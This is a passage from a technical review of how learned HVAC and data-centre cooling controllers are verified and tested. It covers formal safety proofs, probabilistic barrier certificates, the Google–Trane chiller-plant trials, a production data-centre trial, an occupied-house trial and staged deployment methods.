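The performance results come from a simulated five-zone building in January. Compared with the building's default controller, the tree saved 149.6 kWh a month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson, while CLUE, an earlier learned controller, saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. The paper's headline figure, 68.4% more energy saved than CLUE, is the average of the gains in the two cities, roughly 15% and 121%. The tree's combined savings across both cities were 37% higher than CLUE's. Comfort improved by 14.8% on average. The tree took 0.19 milliseconds per decision, compared with 326 for CLUE, so it could run on very cheap hardware.

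### Work since then

The second claim can be hard to prove even when the tree is readable. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, by Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, shows that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a tree keeps a system safe forever, even with the simplest dynamics. The problem is solvable if the system only has to stay safe for a limited time, but the worst cases probably take exponential time to solve.

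Later work on trees has mostly had other aims. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution*, used them to explain HVAC policies, and cut the number of sensors by over 70% while the reduced model behaved much like the original. That could help verification, since fewer inputs mean fewer cases to check. *In Search of Trees* describes how to search for a good tree by testing candidates directly on a system whose equations are hidden, without imitating a neural network.

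The closest successor for buildings is *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, the 2026 study of simulated houses in Morocco. It certifies a neural network that sets the temperatures in eight zones and has 84 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons.

The method starts from recorded states, for which the next temperatures are known. If a new state is close to a recorded one, its next temperatures should be close too. How close depends on the Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how much an output changes per unit change in an input. The researchers multiplied each constant by the distance between neighbouring recorded states and added up the results. Differences in room temperature contributed 0.372 K, other variables such as weather and occupancy 0.277 K, the policy's response 0.332 K and disturbances 0.016 K,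 for a total uncertainty of 0.997 K. The comfort range of 20 to 26 °C has a half-width of 3 K, and subtracting the uncertainty gives the paper's "safety margin" of 2.003 °C.

The theorem requires every recorded next temperature to lie between about 21 and 25 °C, which leaves 0.997 K on each side for unrecorded states, so the margin doesn't mean that rooms stay 2 K away from their limits. The evidence offered for this requirement is that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C all year, which isn't sufficient.

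A bigger problem is how the researchers estimated distances. They took the largest gap between any recorded state and its nearest neighbour, and assumed that every possible state is at least that close to a recorded one. If a room's recorded temperatures run from 21 to 22 °C in steps of 0.1 K, the largest gap is 0.1 K, but 25 °C is 3 K from the nearest record. The records used a typical year's weather, so a severe heatwave could be far from all the data. The researchers also estimated the building's constants from these records, and they acknowledge that the certificate is only as good as those estimates and the conditions they cover.

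The certified policy also differs from the one that produced the headline comfort result. The original policy had at least one zone outside the comfort range in 15.4% of time steps. To get a certificate, the researchers retrained it with a weight of 99% on comfort and 1% on energy. The 27.6% energy saving in the abstract comes from a third policy, which they didn't certify.

### Guarantees with probabilities

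Some disturbances have no maximum size. If errors follow a bell curve, for example, very large ones are rare but possible, so no finite range of temperatures can contain every outcome. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) therefore describes how to search for a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. Such a bound is certain if the model is correct, and unlike the 3/*n* bound from clean test runs, it doesn't depend on which scenarios a tester drew.

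A common method is to find a barrier function *B(T)*. It is never negative, is at least 1 outside the limits, and is at most *b* at the start. If its expected value rises by at most *c* per step, then

$$P(\text{violation within } N \text{ steps}) \le b + cN$$

Suppose the example room now starts within 0.2 K of 20 °C, with 0 °C outdoors and random temperature noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 K per step. With $B = ((T-20)/2)^2$, *b* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.0025, so the chance of a violation within 50 steps is at most 13.5%. Using the fourth power instead of the square lowers the bound to 0.11%. Both bounds are correct, but the true chance is far smaller than either. A high bound can therefore mean that the building is dangerous or that the software chose a poor function.

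*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies a more elaborate version to three connected rooms with the same amount of noise. It took about eight minutes to construct a controller and prove at least a 95% chance that the rooms stay between 17 and 21 °C for 50 steps. In 500 simulated runs of 100 steps, no room left that range. By the 3/*n* rule, those runs suggest a failure rate below 0.6%, well under the 5% that the proof allows. But the proof covers every starting temperature in its stated range, including the worst, while the runs estimate an average over the sampled starting temperatures.

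For neural networks that already exist, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, divide the possible states into cells. A verifier finds the set $A_c$ of actions that the network could choose somewhere in cell *c*. The bound on the chance of eventually failing from that cell is

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\,P(c')$$

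where $T(c' \mid c, a)$ is the probability of moving to cell *c′* and unsafe cells have *P* = 1. The calculation repeats until the values settle. Suppose that in a cell covering 18 to 18.5 °C the network could choose strong heating, with a 1% chance of failure, or weak heating, with 5%. The method uses 5% for the whole cell, even if the network chooses weak heating only in one corner. Splitting the cell gives a tighter bound but takes more computing, and the worst-case cost is exponential in the number of inputs.

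Katz and colleagues tested this on aircraft collision avoidance. In their disturbance model, pilots accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time after an instruction to climb or descend. If real pilots did so more often, the bound would no longer hold. Similarly, a bound for a building that assumes one chiller trip in 1,000 days would no longer hold if the chiller tripped more often.

In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) derive similar bounds for linear systems with Gaussian noise and test them on robot navigation.

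### Network size and number of rooms

The published examples differ enormously in scale, partly because they prove different things.

| Work | Controller | System | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* | Network, 2 layers of 10 neurons | One room | Commands only; found an error |
| An and colleagues | Tree with up to 1,646 leaves | Five-zone building | Direction of commands; the rest estimated |
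| Katz and colleagues | Networks, 5 layers of 25 neurons | Aircraft, four inputs | Bound on the chance of failure |
| *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Network, 2 layers of 128 neurons | Eight zones, 84 inputs | Stays in range, if estimates and data coverage are right |
| *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions* | Designed together with the proof | Three rooms | At least 95% over 50 steps |

Methods that design the controller and the proof together have handled larger numbers of rooms. *Data-Driven Control of Large-Scale Networks with Formal Guarantees* (2024) covers more than 10,000 rooms that store medicines between −0.5 and 0.5 °C. It builds a controller for each room and combines the guarantees. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) presents a method that takes about 0.05 seconds per room and works for any number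 of rooms. These methods work because each room has simple dynamics and exchanges heat only with its neighbours. A single neural network that reads every sensor in a building can't be divided up in this way.

*Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) gives a guarantee for ten rooms, but only that their mean temperatures stay between 18 and 21.8 °C. A room that is equally likely to be at 10 or 30 °C has a mean of 20 °C, so even a formal guarantee can hide extremes, as an average test score can. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* includes a barrier certificate for a building model with four state variables, but the control input is set to zero, so no controller is involved.

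### The model is not the building

Critics object that all these proofs concern a model and a list of disturbances, and a real building can depart from both. The proof for the example room is correct, but it assumes a working heater and an accurate sensor. If the heater fails when the room is at 20 °C and it is 0 °C outdoors, the room cools to 16.2 °C in two steps. If the sensor reads 3 K too high, the policy holds the room at 17.5 °C indefinitely.

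Real proofs have the same gaps. The room models above include noise, weather or heat from neighbouring rooms, but not a tripped chiller or a stuck valve. A proof for one control frequency also may not hold at another, so *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) analyses one policy at several fixed frequencies. A building network that delivers commands late could therefore invalidate a proof even if no equipment fails.

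Simulated tests also depend on a model, and usually on more assumptions than anyone has written down. For a proof, the engineer has to state the assumptions, and can then work out how far off each one can be before the proof fails. In the example room, a temperature that starts between 18 and 22 °C stays in that range as long as the sensor error is at most 2.2 K, which the maintenance team can check. The controls can also monitor the outdoor temperature and the heater, and switch to the fallback controller when either leaves the range that the proof covers, provided that the fallback controller can still handle those conditions.

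A proof also covers the rare cases that random tests tend to miss. If a policy gives a dangerous command in only one millionth of its input range, a complete verifier would find the command and report the reading that causes it.

For now, it probably makes more sense to verify the safety layer than the policy. The layer can be a short, fixed rule with a few inputs, which verifiers handle well, and developers can retrain the policy without invalidating the layer's proof. Marzari and colleagues caution that if developers learn the layer from data, they still have to verify a neural network.

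The building studies here all concern temperature, but an engineer could in principle prove that an isolation room's controls always command the extra exhaust flow described in the previous section, whatever the sensors read. To prove that the air actually moves in the intended direction, the engineer would also need a model of leaks, wind, doors and dampers, with measurements from that room to support each limit used in the model.

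## What have trials in real buildings shown?

Trials in real buildings expose learned controllers to miscalibrated sensors, lost messages and cautious operators, which simulations and proofs tend to leave out. Published trials have shown that learned controllers can run cooling plant for months, or heat a house for weeks, using less energy than conventional control. The trials provide much less evidence about emergencies, because they were short, took place mostly in ordinary conditions and had engineers watching closely.

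### The Google and Trane trials

The usual reference case is a pair of trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes them in unusual detail. One site was a university, where a chiller plant cooled several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

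Every five minutes the controller chose settings such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. A fixed rule set how many chillers ran, because the chillers were not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours and the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

At each step, the controller generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that obeyed 59 fixed limits on the settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each candidate's energy use and 24 other quantities, such as the highest water temperature in the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design and data but different random starting weights. For an upper limit $u_i$, a filter kept candidate *a* only if

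$$\mu_i(a) + \sigma_i(a) \le u_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation. From the candidates that passed all 24 checks, the controller usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it tried a promising but uncertain action instead, to learn more about the plant.

Suppose the limit is 45 °F (7.2 °C) and two candidates both have a predicted peak of 44.2 °F. If the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 °F for the first candidate and 1.0 °F for the second, adding it to the peak gives 44.7 °F, which passes, and 45.2 °F, which fails. This margin grows when the networks disagree. But if their training data contain no chiller trips, all ten networks can agree on a wrong prediction after a trip. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter keeps the plant within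 its limits only if the predictions are correct.

#### A model that ignored the settings

In early versions, the prediction networks often ignored the controller's settings completely. The historical data came from the conventional controller, which hardly ever changed many of its settings, so the networks learned to predict well from the sensor readings alone. A filter built on such a model would predict nearly the same temperature for a safe setting and a dangerous one, even though the model's average error was low.

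The researchers found the flaw by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers at a low load should use more energy than running one. They built a few dozen of these checks, and the combined score became the main test for whether to deploy a new model. They also cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller. A safety tester could check any learned filter the same way, for instance by raising the water temperature setpoint to see whether the predicted peak also rises.

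#### Alternating days

Each trial lasted three months. The learned and conventional controllers alternated daily so that both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays. The researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so savings compared with an average plant might have been higher.

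Alternating between learned and conventional control each day is a good way to measure energy use, but it can hide safety problems. The conventional controller can cool the building back down every second day, preventing the heat build-up that might occur over a week of learned control. A safety analysis should also keep the two hours dropped from every 24, because they include the handovers between controllers, when integral windup or an unnecessary chiller start is most likely.

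Luo and colleagues describe the trial period as a transition between warm and cool weather, although some of the data start in mid-July. The percentage savings were smaller on hot days and at high loads, probably because there is little to optimise when equipment runs near full capacity. An operator who switched back to the conventional controller on the few hottest days would therefore lose only some below-average savings, and would avoid relying on the learned controller when a failure would be most serious.

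#### Violations, changed limits and fallback

Both controllers broke some of the 24 limits. The learned controller met them most of the time, about as often as the conventional one. The paper reports average rates for only one of the trials, and it doesn't report how far the plant went beyond each limit or for how long.

Some of the limits were also wrong. Facility managers had never had to write down every limit in a form that software could apply. Some limits were so strict that both controllers broke them, and others blocked settings that the conventional controller was using. In some steps the limits conflicted, and no candidate passed. The researchers worked with Trane to relax the limits. This was sensible, but a violation rate is hard to interpret if the limits change during the trial. The tester should record each change and score the whole log against both the old and new limits.

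The conventional controller took over automatically if the learned one exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Google's team and the building management provider could also switch the learned controller off if its recommendations worried them. Someone at Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. The paper doesn't report how often any of this happened.

One of the learned controller's successes shows how much these safeguards depended on sensors. A chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor read 45 °F. This saves energy safely if the main sensor is right, but if the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was 2 °F above the limit and the log would contain no violation because the main sensor read 45 °F.

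### A production data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in a working commercial data centre. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed log of past operation, without experiments on the plant or a simulator. The policy set the fan speed and water valve of every air-cooling unit in a server room. For a room with 11 units, it must choose 22 settings based on about 80 measurements.

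The main difficulty is that the log contains only what the old controller did. To help the policy handle less familiar situations, the researchers trained a model of the room to predict each change forwards and backwards in time, and penalised it when the two predictions disagreed. The model's structure also reflects which sensors are near one another and which cooling units affect them.

The reward has no hard temperature limit. For each sensor in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in air, it subtracts a multiple of

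$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,T-\rho}\right)$$

where *T* is the temperature and ρ the safety threshold. This penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above it, so the policy has a reason to keep some margin. But the penalties add up over all the sensors. One sensor 10 degrees too hot counts only slightly more than 14 sensors exactly at the threshold.

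In 2,000 hours of shorter and longer experiments, the researchers report energy savings of 14 to 21% in the cooling system and no violation of any safety or operational limit. This is the strongest published result of the trials described here, but 2,000 hours is only about 83 days. Even if violations occurred independently, seeing none in that time would be consistent with a rate of up to 13 violations a year.

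Zhan and colleagues explain that no safety violations are acceptable in production data centres, so they built a separate test room, with 22 servers and one cooling unit, to compare their method with others. A room like this is a good place to let a controller fail, although its airflow is much simpler than that of a full data hall.

### A winter month in an occupied house

A trial in Indiana gives more detail about what went wrong. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both kinds of controller in the same occupied 1920s house. Each controller sent an hourly setpoint to the thermostat of a heat pump with electric backup heating. The RL controller first learned to imitate the existing control from a month of data. Once installed, it updated its model of the house and its priorities,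 usually once a day.

The RL controller ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. MPC and the ordinary thermostat schedule had alternated two winters earlier, so the researchers adjusted for the weather by fitting a line to each controller's daily energy use against outdoor temperature. Compared with the ordinary schedule, RL saved 20.9% (95% range 2.6 to 38.4%) and MPC saved 18.1% (95% range 4.4 to 30.9%).

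Much of the savings came from keeping the house colder. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C with the ordinary schedule, 19.1 °C with MPC and 18.3 °C with RL, while the occupants' chosen settings averaged 19.5 °C. When the researchers compared days with the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the savings fell to 8.0% for RL and 11.3% for MPC.

The occupants reported discomfort three times during the RL month. The first report came on the second day, after the house had become cold, and the controller quickly learned to give comfort more weight. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that time of day, so a count of temperature violations would have missed them.

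#### A house that sunshine cools

The controller's model of the house also drifted, and by the end of the month one of its parameters implied that sunshine cools the house. The error did little visible harm in this trial, but it could be dangerous in summer, because a controller with the same error would predict that a sunny afternoon needs less cooling. The researchers suggest two causes: the controller never deliberately varied the temperature to learn how the house responds, and the thermostat's sensor was in a different place from the one the model used.

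A safety rule blocked any setpoint below 17 °C from either the RL or the MPC controller. The rule protects occupants from a bad command but not from a heat pump failure.

Communication and measurement failures interrupted the RL trial five times, for about seven days in total. The energy analysis excluded days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation, leaving 23 days of the month. This is reasonable for comparing energy use, but a safety tester would most want to examine the excluded days. For example, if a thermostat keeps its last setpoint when the connection drops, a house could stay at its night temperature until someone notices.

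A lost message can also harm a controller that keeps learning. If the controller sends a setpoint of 20 °C and the thermostat never receives it, the log makes it look as if heating had no effect, and the next update trains the controller on that false example. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data.

#### Earlier trials in homes

This single month added considerably to the evidence. Mulayim and colleagues, drawing on a review of field demonstrations by Khabbazi and colleagues, count only 43 days of earlier RL trials in homes, from four studies that lasted 3, 5, 5 and 30 days. The first study took place in a test room in Belgium and the second in a detached house in Tennessee. The last two used a residential module inside a larger demonstration building in Switzerland and reported the largest energy savings, 27% and 26 to 32%.

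Results from trials in part of a building need particular caution. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) warns that such trials often overstate energy savings, and heat from neighbouring rooms can also make a controller look safer than it is. A room that exchanges heat equally with the outdoors at 0 °C and with neighbouring rooms at 20 °C settles at 10 °C if its heating fails. If the same controller ran the whole building and all the heating failed, every room would eventually approach 0 °C.

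### Company claims

Results that companies publish themselves are often larger and harder to check. In 2016, Google reported that neural-network recommendations had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026), Lazic and colleagues later criticised that claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. They documented a 17.9% reduction in cooling costs from using MPC at Google's data centres.

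Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI controllers, claimed in a press release that its RL controller for liquid-cooled AI servers had reduced temperature overshoot by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control. The tests took place in working data centres during sudden increases in load. An improvement is physically plausible because a PID loop responds only after the coolant warms up, which Phaidra says takes three to five minutes, while its controller responds to the servers' power draw and changes the coolant setpoint within ten seconds.

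The press release doesn't give the length of the tests, the number of load increases, the overshoot in degrees or the number of violations. An 80% reduction could mean 1 K instead of 5 K, or 0.1 K instead of 0.5 K, and only the first would matter much for safety.

Phaidra also proposes using the improvement to run the coolant warmer, which would give up some of the added safety. Suppose the limit is 45 °C and the overshoot is 5 K with PID control and 1 K with the learned controller. The operator could raise the normal temperature from 40 to 44 °C. If the power readings then stopped and control fell back to PID, the next load increase would take the coolant to 49 °C. The most important test for this controller is therefore a sudden load increase just after the power signal fails.

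Other data centres may have similar margins that could be reduced. Jadhav and Liu calculated that the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system pumps 2.9 times as much water as its servers need to stay within their temperature limit. In their simulation, reducing only the flow saved about 20% of the energy, but the extra water gives operators more time to respond if a pump slows down.

According to Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the company trained its airflow controller in a simulator instead of on the working plant because learning online could breach service requirements or even make temperatures unsafe. This is a sound reason to train offline, but the resulting controller still needs a trial.

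### How little a trial can include

| Trial | Time under learned control | Season | Baseline | Reported violations or complaints | Extreme event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chiller plants | About 45 days at each site | Changing, between warm and cool | Tuned rule-based control | Violations at a rate comparable to the baseline | None reported |
| One production data centre | 2,000 hours | Not given in the abstract | Not named in the abstract | None | None mentioned in the abstract |
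| One house in Indiana | 23 days analysed | Winter | Ordinary thermostat schedule | Three reports of discomfort | None reported; one complaint came at −11 °C |
| Liquid-cooled AI servers (company claim) | Not given | Not given | Tuned PID control | Not given | Sudden load increases; no equipment fault mentioned |

A trial of this length would rarely include a serious fault. Suppose, as in the data hall from the section on searching for failures, that a chiller trips on one day in 1,000 and that one day in 20 is hot. The chance of at least one trip during 45 days of learned control is then 4.4%, and the chance of one on a hot day is 0.2%. Alternating between the two controllers makes a fair comparison even harder, because a single trip occurs under only one of them.

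Ullah and colleagues conclude that learned cooling methods have advanced faster than the evidence from deployed systems. None of the trials in the table tested a learned controller on an isolation room, laboratory exhaust, smoke control or a lift.

Trials are much better at revealing common problems that nobody thought to simulate. The chiller-plant trials revealed stuck sensors, sudden jumps in readings, and measurements in different units from the limits. Mulayim and colleagues also cite a comparison of several advanced controllers in a commercial test building, where failures often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms. The lost Wi-Fi connections in the Madrid heat-pump trial were also communication failures.

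These failures come from research papers, not from a search of accident reports, so they don't show whether a learned controller has caused an accident in regular service. Research papers probably also leave out some of the worst attempts, because a team that abandons a trial early may have little to publish. In the Indiana house, for example, the researchers' first choice of algorithm proved unworkable, and the published results cover a month of running a heavily modified version.

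### When operators step in before harm

Operators switch off a controller without waiting for servers to shut down or a resident to fall ill. They are right to intervene, but this makes a trial with no violations harder to interpret. Suppose a data hall comes within 1 K of its temperature limit twelve times during a trial. Operators take over ten times, and the other two times the temperature drops without intervention. The log contains no violations, but without the operators there could have been anywhere from zero to ten.

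A tester should therefore report takeovers alongside violations, with the operator's reason for each. Some takeovers will have been unnecessary, because an operator can step in when a learned controller does something unfamiliar but harmless. To estimate how many takeovers prevented a violation, the tester can start a simulator from the recorded state at each one and let the learned controller continue.

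The tester also has to decide which controller is responsible for violations after an operator takes over. If the operator switches to the conventional controller at 31 °C and the hall reaches 33 °C ten minutes later, the conventional controller was running when the temperature passed the 32 °C limit. Assigning the violation to whichever controller was active would therefore blame the wrong one. It is fairer to assign the whole event to the learned controller, at least until the temperature has returned to normal.

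Luo and colleagues found some data problems during their trial only because they were watching the controller closely. A vendor that later runs the same controller in hundreds of buildings is unlikely to watch each one as carefully, so the trial may have had a safeguard that regular operation lacks.

### Getting more evidence from the same building

#### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the learned controller receives live sensor readings and calculates its actions, but the conventional controller keeps running the plant. Damavandi and colleagues describe a similar first stage for digital twins, which are computer models that receive data from a real building. In that stage, the twin only monitors the plant, and the existing controls stay unchanged.

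An operator can leave the learned controller in shadow for a whole year at little risk, even through a heatwave or a real chiller trip, and compare its proposals with what the conventional controller did. The shadow period can reveal missing readings, impossible commands and moments when no action satisfies all the limits.

In shadow operation, the building never responds to the learned controller's proposals. Suppose the conventional controller keeps a hall at 22 °C, and the learned controller proposes a setpoint that would let it warm to 25 °C. At the next step, the learned controller still receives a reading of 22 °C. If a chiller then trips, the log records the learned controller's response from 22 °C, not from the warmer hall it would have created. Shadow operation can therefore reveal a bad decision, but it can't show that a series of reasonable-looking decisions keeps the building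 safe.

#### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation uses a log from one controller to estimate how another would have performed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the first the logging policy, μ, and the second the target policy, π. One standard method gives more weight to recorded periods in which the logging policy happened to act as the target policy would:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}$$

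$C_i$ is the violation in period *i*, and each ratio compares how likely the two policies were to choose the recorded action *a* after the recorded history *h*.

Suppose the old controller picked one of two setpoints at random every five minutes, and the new policy always picks the higher one. On average, only one hour in $2^{12}$ = 4,096 would have the higher setpoint in all twelve steps. That hour would get a weight of 4,096, and every other hour would get zero. A month has about 720 hours, so it would most likely contain no usable hour.

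Conventional controllers don't choose actions at random, so logs from real buildings are usually less informative than randomized data. If the old controller never used a setpoint, its log contains no evidence about what that setpoint does. The small share of exploratory actions in the chiller-plant trials helps with this, but exploring near a safety limit can be dangerous.

The log must also include everything that influenced both the action and the result. If an operator starts a second chiller because they hear the first making a strange noise, running two chillers will be associated in the log with trouble that the second chiller didn't cause. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for comparing a new policy with a similar old one in ordinary weather.

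#### Staged authority

Staged authority gives a learned controller more control as evidence accumulates. Damavandi and colleagues describe digital twins that, after a monitoring stage, forecast conditions and suggest setpoints for the building's standard control loops to carry out. In a later stage, an operator could let the controller send setpoints directly, but only within a narrow range.

In one of the chiller plants, the full range for the chillers' water temperature was 40 to 52 °F. An operator could begin with 42 to 44 °F, then allow up to 48 °F, and open the full range only after a summer. This limits the harm from a bad command at each stage. But a good record at 44 °F is weak evidence about 50 °F, so each wider range needs its own tests. Similarly, a controller that has run only in spring should not automatically keep control in the first heatwave.

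#### Deliberate fault tests

Engineers can also cause a fault instead of waiting years for one. They might stop a chiller, disconnect the network or freeze a sensor reading that the controller receives, while independent sensors protect the building. Before starting, they need to agree on the temperature at which they will stop the test, and have a standby chiller running.

Such tests are safer at light load. At a quarter of full load, the hall from the section on safety layers would warm by roughly 2.5 °C during the chiller's ten-minute restart, instead of 10 °C. The test would still show how quickly the controller detects the trip, whether the fallback takes over and how long the restart really takes. Engineers can then use those times to calculate the safe starting temperature at full load.

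A mild-weather test can't show how a chiller behaves at the limit of its capacity, or whether heat would cause a second machine to trip. It also covers only the faults the engineers chose. Even so, one afternoon of such tests would give more direct evidence about a chiller trip than a three-month trial in which no chiller trips.

The same approach could probably work in an isolation room with no patient in it. Engineers could close the exhaust damper, open the door and measure which way the air moves and for how long. The test would have to include the lowest airflow the learned controller is allowed to set, because a stuck damper is most likely to reverse the flow at that setting.
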